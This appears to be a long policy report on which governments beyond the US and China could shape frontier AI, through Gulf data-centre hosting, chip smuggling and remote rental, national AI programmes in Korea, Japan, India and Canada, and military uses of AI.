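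Only a small part of this is close to working. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reported that the first 200 megawatts were almost finished and due to start up by the end of 2026. OpenAI's Texas site fits about 100,000 GB200 chips into slightly more than 200 megawatts. With the same chips, the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would have about 250,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 1 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The complete gigawatt would have about as much as Anthropic alone used at that time.

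| Project | Under way | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus (UAE) | First 200 MW almost finished | 1 GW for Stargate UAE, 5 GW for the whole campus |
| Oxagon campus (Saudi Arabia) | First 100 MW under construction | 1.5 GW |
| Humain's total capacity (Saudi Arabia) | Up to 84 MW in its latest Nvidia deal | 1.7 GW in 2027, 3 GW by 2030, over 6 GW by 2034 |

The full Abu Dhabi campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026) in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. The government would therefore need to expand the country's power supply along with the campus.

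Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, Humain, has an even larger gap between plans and progress. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that building has begun on the Red Sea coast. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) reports that the cloud company Nebius has made a preliminary agreement to take half of the first 100 megawatts, starting in late 2027. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that the latest Nvidia deal includes 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer. Humain has other chip deals too, but it would need many more customers to fill 1.7 gigawatts.

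It would also need a lot more money. At Stargate UAE's price, 1.7 gigawatts would cost about $51 billion. Humain wants to depend less on its shareholders and is trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion through a data-centre fund, EnterpriseAM reports.

The Gulf states also own part of the American AI industry. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, has bought minority stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. These stakes give Abu Dhabi a share of the profits and access to executives, but not control over which models the companies train.

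### What can a host do with a data centre?

A host government can act most quickly by cutting off the power. Carnegie estimates revenue of nearly $200 million a month for 100 megawatts, so a month-long shutdown of a one-gigawatt site would cost almost $2 billion in revenue. A government can also ration electricity, for example by cutting supply on hot afternoons, or offer extra power only in return for something it wants.

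Inspectors can check that the chips are where the owner says they are, and officials can demand to know who rents them. Finding out what the tenants are training is much harder, because servers look the same whether they are running a translation service or training a model to write malware. To learn this, a government would need records from the operator or the developer.

Hosts can also set conditions before a company builds, or refuse the project. In September 2025, Brazil's government offered tax breaks on data-centre equipment to operators that reserved 10 percent of their capacity for the domestic market. The offer was a provisional measure, which lapses unless Congress approves it. Other governments could ask for a share of the computing power instead of money. The Malaysian state of Johor turned down nearly 30 percent of data-centre applications in the second half of 2024, partly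 to protect its water and power supplies.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare large hosts to members of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries. They think a country with even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could do real harm by credibly threatening to take that compute offline. But an oil exporter owns its oil and can keep producing it for decades, whereas data-centre owners replace their chips every three to six years and most host countries can't make the replacements.

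The economist Raymond Vernon described how a foreign company loses bargaining power once it has built a mine, because it can't take the mine with it if the government raises taxes. He called this the "obsolescing bargain". A data centre is partly like a mine, since the owner can't easily move the building or its power connection. But the chips soon become outdated and the host needs the company to supply new ones, so a government that breaks its promises could be left with old equipment.

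Seizing the data centre would not solve this. If soldiers took over a site where an American company was running its latest model, the company could cut off remote access, stop updating the model and perhaps delete it before anyone copied it. The soldiers would still have the chips and could run an open-weight model on them, but some of the chips would soon fail. When Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and faults in the chips or their memory caused nearly half of them. Engineers can fix many such problems with a restart, but others need spare parts that Washington could withhold.

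The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other technology, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The deal gave the UAE access to technology that few countries can buy on such a scale, but it also made the country more dependent on the United States.

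Hosting can also help a government persuade developers to work with its companies. UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed in November to help Abu Dhabi's state oil company, ADNOC, plan its oil production. This could be valuable to ADNOC without giving the government any say over OpenAI's next model. A host could also lose its access to American models. Washington's June 2026 directive on Anthropic applied to foreign users wherever the chips were.

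### What has the Iran war changed?

Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain in March 2026. In a video released the next month, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times.

An executive at a state-owned AI company told El Colombiano that work at Stargate UAE "never stopped". But six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the UAE was rethinking the rest of the campus. They said it would probably spread the data centres around the country, and was considering adding air defences and putting some sites underground. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Spreading out the data centres would make them harder to destroy, but might make them less useful for a large training run.

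Soliman argues that Gulf data centres are defensible, citing figures through May 6 that show about 93 percent of Iran's 2,201 ballistic missiles and 95 percent of its 5,208 drones failed to hit anything. But the other 403 missiles and drones did hit. If Iran sent 20 drones at one data centre and the defences had a 95 percent chance of stopping each, there would be a 64 percent chance of at least one getting through.

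Phillips-Robins and colleagues also modelled the war's effect on profits. If the war delayed construction by six months, raised building costs by 10 percent and added insurance costing 0.5 percent of the investment each year, a data centre in the UAE would be worth 1.7 percent less than one in the United States. With a year's delay and twice the extra building and insurance costs, the gap would grow to 7.8 percent and the UAE would fall to sixth place.

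Even the second scenario may underestimate insurance costs. The paper cites an estimate that $100 million of war cover in the Gulf cost $5 million, or 5 percent, after the fighting began. At Stargate UAE's price, a 100-megawatt site costs about $3 billion, so fully insuring it at that rate would cost $150 million, compared with $30 million a year in the model's worse scenario. Owners might insure only part of the site, and the price could fall if peace lasted.

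The war may affect AI more by reducing the Gulf's investments. Oil money supplies the Gulf's investment funds. According to Epoch AI, the Strait of Hormuz used to carry 20 million barrels of oil a day, while pipelines around it were carrying just over 5 million in April. Saudi Arabia and the UAE said in March, however, that they would not change their investment strategies. Epoch AI puts Gulf investment in AI at tens of billions of dollars a year, which is a lot for a company trying to raise money but small next to total AI capital spending, which may soon exceed $1 trillion a year. Even before the war, Epoch AI's writer doubted that the Gulf would ever host more than about a tenth of the world's AI data centres.

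### How do chips reach China through other countries?

A smuggler needs a buyer outside China that can order restricted chips without attracting attention. The buyer tells the supplier that the servers containing the chips are for its own data centre. Once the servers arrive, a broker relabels them or hides them among ordinary computer parts and ships them to China. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so resellers there can advertise them openly.

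In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers found 72 AI servers declared as computer parts in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's airport. They were worth about $13 million, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). The total smuggling trade is probably far larger. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The seized servers were worth 0.4 percent of that $3.2 billion gap. Differences in how the two countries classify goods or count re-exports could explain some of the gap, so it is evidence of smuggling but doesn't establish how much occurred.

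Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to reach a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025. The first starts with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted. Epoch AI discounts allegations that may be wrong, then scales up the total on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling, which gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of resellers in China by their likely sales and gives about 700,000. The similar results support each other, but both depend on guesses about unobserved trade.

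Two cases account for most of the alleged diversion. In the larger one, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider. According to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, but Nvidia's records showed only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

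The missing 50,000 chips don't prove that Megaspeed smuggled anything, and Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no evidence of diversion. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, says some of Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. Malaysia and Singapore would each have had only part of the information, because the chips were in Malaysian data centres while Megaspeed's legal records were in Singapore.

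### Why is remote access harder to police?

A Chinese company can avoid smuggling chips by renting them abroad. It signs a contract with a data-centre owner, often through a foreign subsidiary, and sends its training data over a network. Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers instead flew to Malaysia with the data on hard drives, and planned to bring the finished models home. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about one terabyte, so it could fit on a pocket-sized drive.

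Renting chips was generally legal under American rules until November 2026, as long as neither the customer nor its purpose was restricted. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide about a third of China's compute suitable for frontier training, so Southeast Asian governments could affect China's frontier developers without having frontier developers of their own.

Washington first pressed Malaysia about physical shipments. In March 2025, it asked the country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and Malaysia's trade minister set up a task force, according to Fortune (2025). Since July 2025, exporters have needed a Malaysian permit and had to give 30 days' notice before sending advanced American AI chips out of the country or through it. The notice gives officials time to investigate suspicious cargo, but the rule doesn't cover a data centre tenant that uses chips inside Malaysia,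 because only data leaves the country.

Malaysia has good reasons not to drive customers away. It attracted over $25 billion of data-centre investment in the 18 months to March 2025, according to The Decoder's *US aims to stop Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. TrendForce (2025) reports that Supermicro's factory in Johor can make 5,000 server racks a month, and that Alibaba opened its third Malaysian data centre in July 2025. Malaysia could lose business by checking Chinese tenants strictly, but it could lose more if the United States restricted its chip imports.

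The other hosts have similar incentives but different things to offer:

- Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022 to save land and power, which pushed many projects into Johor. It now chooses among applicants, and its courts can investigate the trading companies based there. In 2025, prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers sent to Malaysia.
- Indonesia has sites such as Oracle's on Batam. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that an Indonesian telecoms company had bought about 2,300 Nvidia chips for a Shanghai start-up to use.
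- Thailand approved a $3.8 billion data-hosting project by TikTok in January 2025. TikTok belongs to ByteDance, though a site for storing videos need not be suitable for training AI models.
- Brazil is too far away to be an obvious smuggling route to China, but it has plenty of wind and water power. TikTok plans a huge data centre in the north-eastern state of Ceará.

### Does hosting give governments influence over frontier AI?

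For now, hosting gives most of these governments income and better access to technology, but little influence over American frontier development. Developers do most of their work in the United States and could move some of their foreign work there if a host made unreasonable demands. Moving it would become harder if American electricity shortages and local opposition pushed more frontier training abroad. A host with several gigawatts of working chips could then ask developers to run safety tests before it approved more electricity, and a developer in a hurry might agree.

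Hosts have more influence over Chinese development, because Chinese companies have fewer places to get chips. If Malaysia expelled its Chinese tenants, they would have trouble finding as many good chips at home, and could rent elsewhere only if another host accepted them. The new American rule makes this a real choice for Malaysia, since its officials are better placed than American ones to find out who is really using the chips.

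## Do the programmes of South Korea, Japan, India and Canada give their governments influence?

South Korea, Japan, India and Canada are paying for their own AI models, chips, data and researchers to depend less on American and Chinese companies. These sovereign AI programmes give the governments some say over the AI their own citizens use, but have almost no effect on how American companies develop frontier models.

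| Country | Main programme | Public money | Computing power | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Frontier AI project, from March 2027 | 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) | 10,000 Nvidia Rubin chips | To be chosen from applicants |
| Japan | Noetra | Up to 1 trillion yen ($6 billion) | 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips | Noetra |
| India | IndiaAI Mission | 104 billion rupees ($1.2 billion) | Over 38,000 chips of various kinds | Sarvam, BharatGen and others |
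| Canada | Sovereign compute strategy | C$2 billion ($1.4 billion) | Public supercomputers and private data centres | Cohere and others |

All four programmes rely on American chip designs. Brookings points out that Noetra's chips would remain exposed to US jurisdiction even though they are in Japan. A government that fell out with Washington would have trouble getting more chips, and its models would soon go out of date. Data and skilled staff stay useful for longer, although an engineer trained at public expense can take a job in California.

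### South Korea's contest

South Korea's science ministry launched a contest in June 2025 to build a national foundation model, a large general model that others can adapt. The model was meant to reach at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026). The ministry chose five teams and planned to eliminate them in stages until two were left.

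In January 2026, South Korea's science ministry dropped NC AI from its sovereign AI programme for weak performance and Naver, the country's leading search company, for breaking a rule on independence. Naver had scored well, but its model used a vision encoder, the part that turns images into data, with weights from Alibaba's Qwen. The Korea Herald's *Korea's sovereign AI push stumbles over 'from scratch' rule* reports that the ministry wanted teams to train all their weights from scratch, partly to avoid problems with foreign licences. Critics replied that reusing such parts is standard practice. Alibaba could not have taken back weights that Naver had already downloaded, so the rule's main benefit was probably that Korean engineers learned to do the training themselves.

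The start-up Motif Technologies joined the contest late, and the ministry eliminated it in August. This was surprising, because Motif's model had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the models of the three surviving teams scored 37 (Upstage), 35 (SK Telecom) and 31 (LG AI Research). The ministry allotted 40 points to benchmarks, 35 to experts' opinions and 25 to users' opinions (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*).

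Motif complained that its 16-point lead over LG on the index shrank to about four points in a part of the contest worth 25 points. The ministry would get this result by treating the index as a mark out of 100 and awarding a quarter of it. If it had instead given the best team all 25 points and the others a proportional share, LG would have been about 8.5 points behind. The scores from experts and users could still have outweighed that gap. Motif also asked whether the users knew whose model they were testing, since people may favour a famous brand. The ministry said that its criteria reflected practical use as well as performance, and that the companies had agreed to them.

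None of the survivors is near the 95 percent goal, judging by the best American model's score of 65 in November. The comparison is rough because the index's tests change over time, but the gap is large.

### A second attempt at the frontier

The government now plans a separate frontier project. Nam (2026) says in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that it should compete with the leading Chinese open-weight models. The government would fund it by buying shares, possibly in a new company that brings together the country's best developers, rather than by giving grants. Private companies would have to match the government's investment.

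About 3.9 trillion won would go on the 10,000 Rubin chips. That is nearly $290,000 per chip, so the money probably also covers things like servers, buildings and running costs. By Nvidia's published figures, a Rubin chip is four to nine times as fast as an H100, depending on the arithmetic precision. The project would therefore have the equivalent of 40,000 to 90,000 H100s, at most 8 percent of what Anthropic alone used at the end of 2025.

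The other 800 billion won is for training data. The target is about one trillion tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads (서, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*). Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion, so the government must be hoping to buy better data, not just more of it.

The project is part of a large increase in spending. The science ministry's AI budget will rise 84 percent to 9.4 trillion won in 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026). The Straits Times' *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027* puts the government's total planned spending on AI and semiconductors at $16 billion. That is about 2 percent of what Goldman Sachs expected five American technology companies to invest in 2026. A national fund of state and private money will put over 10 trillion won more into AI-related industries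 in 2027, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Public Growth Fund to invest over 10 trillion won in AI-related sectors*.

The original contest will continue, with two winners due in February 2027. Each will get 1,000 chips and can either join the frontier project or adapt its model for particular industries. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) cites Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University, who thinks companies and public bodies will use the frontier project's model if it succeeds and ignore those from the contest. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, says many industries need something cheaper and more specialised than a frontier model. He could be right, but such industries could also adapt a foreign open-weight model.

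As a shareholder, the government could ask for safety tests or oppose the release of the model's weights. This would give it influence over one developer, but that influence would matter abroad only if the developer's model were good enough for foreigners to want it.

### Can South Korean law bind foreign developers?

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) calls South Korea the first country to set safety requirements for frontier AI, though the EU, which isn't a country, set them earlier. The Act regulates high-performance models, defined mainly by how much computing went into them, and high-impact systems, defined by their use, for example in health care. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that one system can fall into both groups and be subject to two sets of duties.

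Developers of high-performance models must identify, assess and reduce the models' risks. The US International Trade Administration says the criteria for such models include training with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Given 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, each winner of the original contest would need more than three years to do that much computing. The frontier project could do it in one to three months, so its model may be the first Korean one to face these duties, which for now mostly affect foreign companies.

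Large foreign providers also have to name a representative in South Korea. The Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI* says the rule applies to companies with at least a million daily users in the country, among others, and that OpenAI and Google qualify.

The maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $21,000), and the ministry has promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year. The law firm Cooley (2026) lists the offences that can lead to a fine, such as refusing an inspection or disobeying a corrective order. Failing to assess a model's risks is not on the list, so the ministry could probably fine a developer for this only after the developer disobeyed an order to do the assessment.

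The ministry's power to suspend an unsafe service matters much more. South Korea has already shown that it can keep a foreign AI product off the market. DeepSeek withdrew its app from Korean app stores in February 2025 after the privacy regulator raised concerns, and brought it back in April after changing its privacy policy.

Suspending ChatGPT would be harder. OpenAI said in 2025 that South Korea had more paying subscribers than any country except the United States, so a suspension would reduce the company's revenue, but it would also deprive Korean users of a product better than any domestic alternative. The US government might also retaliate, since South Korea promised in a 2025 trade deal that its digital rules wouldn't discriminate against American companies. South Korea could put far more pressure on the AI industry by restricting sales of high-bandwidth memory, but this would hurt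 SK Hynix and Samsung.

Some South Korean lawmakers want to give the government stronger powers. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counts nine bills proposed to amend the Act in about six weeks last summer. One would let the state designate and supervise models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Another would require companies to set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do.

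### Why is Japan building AI for robots?

Japan has mostly given up competing on chatbots. Its main programme is Noetra, a company launched in July 2026 with 44 investors, including SoftBank, Sony, Honda and NEC. Noetra will build models that interpret images, sound and movement well enough to control robots and factory machines. Its head, Hironobu Tamba, who left SoftBank to run it, calls it a "last chance" for Japan (Stan, 2026, *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan*).

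Much of the public money is meant for Noetra's early work. *Japan to buy Nvidia Rubin chips to build an AI for robots* (2026) reports that the government has allocated 387.3 billion yen ($2.4 billion) through March 2027, and that the data centre will use about 140 megawatts. The centre should open in Sakai, near Osaka, in 2028, according to *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news site 台灣產經新聞網. Noetra plans to show its first model by March 2027 and to have one that can predict events in the physical world by 2030.

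Like Germany, Japan has decades of data from its factories. The companies that own the data compete with each other and don't want to share it. Brookings suggests federated training, in which each factory trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends back only the changes to the model's parameters. Noetra could then combine the changes without seeing the data.

But China has even more robots to learn from. It installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and had about 4.5 times as many in use as Japan. Brookings therefore thinks Japan should aim for customers such as hospitals, power grids and ports, which may not trust a Chinese control system at any price. If Japanese models became common there, Japan's government could help decide how safe such machines have to be. It could do this largely by itself because it is Noetra's main funder, and it would lose little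 by trying.

Japan's government has much less power over general-purpose models. Its AI Promotion Act, in full effect since September 2025, imposes no fines. The government can investigate misuse of AI, give companies guidance and ask them to cooperate. In October 2025, for example, it asked OpenAI not to let its Sora video generator infringe the copyrights of Japanese anime and games. A developer that wants Japanese customers has reason to listen to such requests, but it can refuse.

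SoftBank is the most important Japanese participant in frontier AI, and the Japanese government doesn't control it. SoftBank is a founding partner of OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project, and by February 2026 it had committed almost $65 billion to OpenAI for a stake of about 13 percent. That is more than ten times the public money promised to Noetra. The government can press SoftBank informally, but it has no ordinary legal power to tell the company what its American partners should build.

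Japan's government is helping to pay for AI infrastructure in the United States. In a 2025 trade deal, it promised $550 billion of investment there, and one of the first projects announced was a huge gas power plant in Ohio led by a SoftBank company. Japan could refuse to finance a project, but the deal lets the United States raise tariffs if it does.

### India's users and engineers

India matters to AI companies mainly because it has so many customers. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in February 2026 that 100 million people there used ChatGPT every week, more than in any country except the United States. Many don't pay much, and in November 2025 OpenAI began offering Indians a free year of its cheapest subscription, so losing India would hurt its growth more than its current revenue.

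The IndiaAI Mission, approved in 2024, helps start-ups and researchers rent chips from private companies at a subsidised price of about 65 rupees (70 US cents) an hour. The government had arranged access to more than 38,000 chips by early 2026 and announced 20,000 more. Even if all of them were as fast as an H100, they would have about 5 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used at the end of 2025.

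India's government chose the Bengaluru start-up Sarvam to build a national language model and promised it 4,096 H100 chips for six months. At full use, the chips could perform about 2.5 × 10^25 operations in that time, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but a quarter of California's threshold for a frontier model. Sarvam presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in February 2026. The models are most useful for Indian languages, which foreign developers have less reason to serve well.

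India has made foreign companies change their products before. The central bank required payment companies to store data about Indian payments in India. In July 2021 it barred Mastercard from adding customers for not complying, and it lifted the ban in June 2022 after Mastercard complied. The government also banned TikTok in 2020, when the app had around 200 million Indian users. India could probably, on its own, require AI developers to store data locally or test their models in Hindi. These rules would change what Indian users get, but developers could keep the same model everywhere else.

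India's government has so far mostly avoided strict rules for AI. In March 2024, it told companies to get permission before releasing under-tested models, but it dropped the requirement within two weeks, after start-ups and investors objected. Its November 2025 guidelines rely on existing laws.

Strict rules could also reduce investment in India. In late 2025, Google promised $15 billion for an AI data-centre hub in Visakhapatnam, and Microsoft promised $17.5 billion for cloud and AI infrastructure. In its 2026 budget, the Indian government offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 if they served the rest of the world from Indian data centres.

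India's technology workforce gives the government less influence than its size suggests. The industry employs nearly six million people, many of them at American companies or serving American clients. The government can't order engineers to leave those jobs, and limiting their work would damage one of India's largest export industries.

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. Its voluntary declaration had the support of 88 countries and international organisations at first, including the United States and China. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others made more specific commitments to publish general data on how people use AI and to improve tests of their models in more languages. Better language tests could help with safety, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. The summit set no binding limits on frontier models,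 and the American delegation rejected global governance of AI.

### Canada's research and its one large developer

Canadian researchers did much of the work that made modern AI possible. In 2017, Canada became the first country with a national AI strategy, which gave C$125 million to research, much of it through institutes in Toronto, Montreal and Edmonton. Canada has had trouble turning this research into control over companies. Google bought Geoffrey Hinton's Toronto start-up in 2013, and one of his students, Ilya Sutskever, later helped found OpenAI.

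Cohere, in Toronto, is Canada's best-known AI developer. Investors valued it at about $7 billion in September 2025. It sells to companies and governments that want to run models on their own computers, so it has reason to keep them small. Its Command A model, released in 2025, needs only two chips. Schwab and colleagues estimate that Cohere, like Mistral, is below California's frontier threshold. Canada could block a foreign takeover of Cohere or require it to test its models, but neither would affect the leading developers.

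Canada's compute plan, announced in 2024, includes up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers, up to C$700 million for commercial data centres and up to C$300 million to help companies buy computing time. Canada also gave Cohere up to C$240 million for computing power at a new data centre in Ontario. The American company CoreWeave was to run the site, so Cohere would have access to chips in Canada but still depend on American suppliers.

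Public pressure has had more effect on OpenAI than Canada's AI programmes. In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the year before without telling the police. Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's executives, and the company promised to refer such cases to the police more readily. Canada had no AI law that required this, but the publicity and the threat of such a law were apparently enough. A government seems unlikely to get the same result on a technical matter such as how a developer tests for loss of control.

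Canada also has a lot to lose in a dispute with the United States, which bought about three-quarters of its goods exports in 2024. In June 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's tax on large digital companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. Prime Minister Mark Carney told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that middle powers had to act together. He said that on AI they should not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning the great powers and the largest cloud companies.

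### Is a national model worth the money?

The strongest practical objection to national models is that better ones already exist. Brookings notes that Chinese open-weight models close to the frontier cost very little to obtain, and says governments should be willing to adapt them rather than duplicate them "for symbolic reasons". Segal adds that if AI begins to improve itself rapidly, countries that are behind may never catch up. Schwab and colleagues cite Anton Leicht's view that pursuing sovereignty is a misjudged reflex that leaves these states on a "permanent periphery".

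Supporters reply that a national model is insurance against losing access to foreign ones, since a model that is a year behind is much better than none. Anthropic's suspension of two models in June 2026 showed that foreign users can lose access suddenly.

The value of this insurance depends on what a country would use without it. Suppose a country with a $2 trillion economy, about the size of South Korea's, would lose 1 percent of its output, or $20 billion, if it were cut off from foreign AI services for a year. A national model that prevented half the loss would save $10 billion. If the model cost $3.5 billion, it would be worth buying if the chance of a cut-off during its useful life were more than 35 percent. But if a free Chinese model that the country had already downloaded would prevent 40 percent of the loss, the national model would save only another $2 billion, which is less than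 it cost, even if the cut-off were certain.

The numbers are invented, but the comparison that matters is with a downloaded model, and it favours spending on chips and on people who can run, repair and retrain models. South Korea is already paying for something like this. 서 reports that its "AI for All" programme will offer the public free chatbots based on Korean models, and that officials think about 2,000 rented B200 chips can serve 10 million people a day. At that rate, just over 10,000 could serve the whole country. AI agents that work for hours need far more computing than a chatbot, so that many chips would keep basic services going but would not replace everything that Korean companies now buy from abroad.

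Training a model from scratch makes more sense as insurance in case Chinese and American developers stop publishing good open-weight models. The models already downloaded would then fall further behind each year, and a country would need engineers who had trained a large model before. It could keep such a team in practice by training a much smaller model than the frontier projects are aiming for.

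## Which governments could shape AI through war and weapons?

Military power can affect AI in three ways. Armies at war show others which AI weapons work and how little human control they need. AI can change how leaders judge a nuclear threat and how long they have to respond. And a government that fears a rival's AI project can threaten to wreck it.

### What have armies let AI decide?

An autonomous weapon chooses and attacks targets without a person approving each one. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports growing use of such weapons in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars. But in the best-documented cases, a person still made at least one of the important decisions.

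Many Ukrainian drones can finish an attack by themselves. The pilot flies the drone by video and marks a target, and software keeps it on course if Russian jamming cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in March 2025 that the software raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the middle of each range, an army would need about seven drones per hit without the software and fewer than two with it. Her evidence came largely from Ukrainians who build or use the drones, so the exact figures are uncertain.

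Ukrainian units have also used software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 attacks, according to a Wall Street Journal report from September 2025. Soldiers chose the target area and gave permission to strike, and the drones coordinated with each other to determine which would attack and when. In June 2025, Ukraine's security service smuggled 117 drones into Russia and attacked airbases that house nuclear-capable bombers. The service said pilots flew the drones remotely and some drones used AI to continue along a planned route after losing their signal. Satellite images confirm that about a dozen aircraft were destroyed or badly damaged, but the service is the only source for the claim about AI.

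Russia has a drone called the V2U that can find and choose its own targets, according to Ukrainian military intelligence. Ukrainian engineers who took one apart in 2025 found a small Chinese-made computer with an Nvidia chip. The hardware could run image-recognition software in flight, but it doesn't show whether the drone ever attacked a target no person had chosen.

Israel has reportedly used AI to identify people to attack. Six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers approved the targets, but one said he spent about 20 seconds on each. The officers also said the army knew that about 10 percent of the names were wrong, or up to 3,700 people. The army replied that the system was only a database and that analysts checked every target independently. Outsiders can't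 settle the dispute because the officers were anonymous, but a 20-second review would be a weak check on the system's errors.

Türkiye influences other armies mainly through exports. According to a CNAS dataset, it made about 65 percent of the world's armed-drone sales between 2018 and 2023. Most of these drones have remote pilots. The small Kargu-2 may be an exception. In 2021, a panel of UN experts reported that it had been used against retreating soldiers in Libya and could attack without a link to an operator. The panel didn't establish that it had attacked without that link, and the manufacturer says a person must approve each attack.

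China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders have to judge its programmes from parades, purchasing documents and research papers. It displayed uncrewed combat aircraft and robot "wolves" at a parade in September 2025. Reuters reported the next month that researchers in Xi'an had used DeepSeek's model to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work they said would take human planners 48 hours. The researchers could measure the model's speed in a laboratory but couldn't test whether its assessments would hold up in a war.

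Armies copy weapons that work, even from much weaker countries. The Pentagon's cheap LUCAS attack drone, unveiled in 2025, is modelled on Iran's Shahed. In January 2026, Ukraine's defence minister said allies would be able to train AI on his country's battlefield data, which no army at peace could collect for itself. Ukraine and Russia may therefore have as much influence as the United States on how much control soldiers keep over small drones.

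Foreign suppliers can limit that influence. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reports that the American company SpaceX has intermittently slowed the satellite service that Ukraine uses to launch drones. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit after reports that the unit had used them to store Palestinians' phone calls. Canada had less success when it stopped selling Türkiye cameras for its drones in 2020, because the drone manufacturer Baykar switched to Turkish ones.

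Rules about large data centres would barely affect drones like these, because their software can run on small, cheap chips.

### How much influence does Russia have?

Russia's AI industry is small. MUFG counted 183 new language models and attributed none to Russia. Russia's main developers are the bank Sberbank and the search company Yandex, which built one of its 2025 models on the weights of Alibaba's Qwen.

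Sanctions prevent Russia from buying advanced chips openly. Bloomberg found that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 of Dell's most advanced AI servers to Russia in five months of 2024. At eight chips per server, that would be about 8,900 chips, which would provide less than 1 percent of the computing power that Anthropic alone used at the end of 2025. Russia has other chips, but there is no sign that it has enough for frontier training, and frontier AI would advance at the same pace if Russia stopped developing AI.

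Russia has more than 5,000 nuclear warheads, according to The Straits Times, and some of the world's most capable state hackers. In 2017, its military intelligence service released the NotPetya malware in Ukraine. It spread around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, by an American government estimate. In 2024, Microsoft said that Russian hackers had stolen executives' emails and got into some of its source code. Hackers with the same skills could steal a frontier model's weights. Russia would need a lot of chips to serve the stolen model to many users, but a team of hackers could run it on a few servers.

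Russian hackers have already made some use of other countries' models. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team found malware that sent requests to a Qwen model on Hugging Face and ran the commands it got back. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to Russian military intelligence.

Russia is also a permanent member of the UN Security Council, so it can veto any binding resolution on AI there, as can the United States, China, Britain and France. The veto lets Russia block rules but not create them. Similarly, its nuclear weapons make it very hard for anyone to impose AI rules on Russia by force, but Russia couldn't credibly threaten to use them to make an American company run safety tests.

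### Could AI change a nuclear decision?

Even without controlling missiles, AI could affect a nuclear crisis by sorting satellite images, warning of an attack or recommending a response. Leaders with only minutes to decide might accept its output. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports experts' concern that false or corrupted data could "poison" such systems and lead to a hasty launch.

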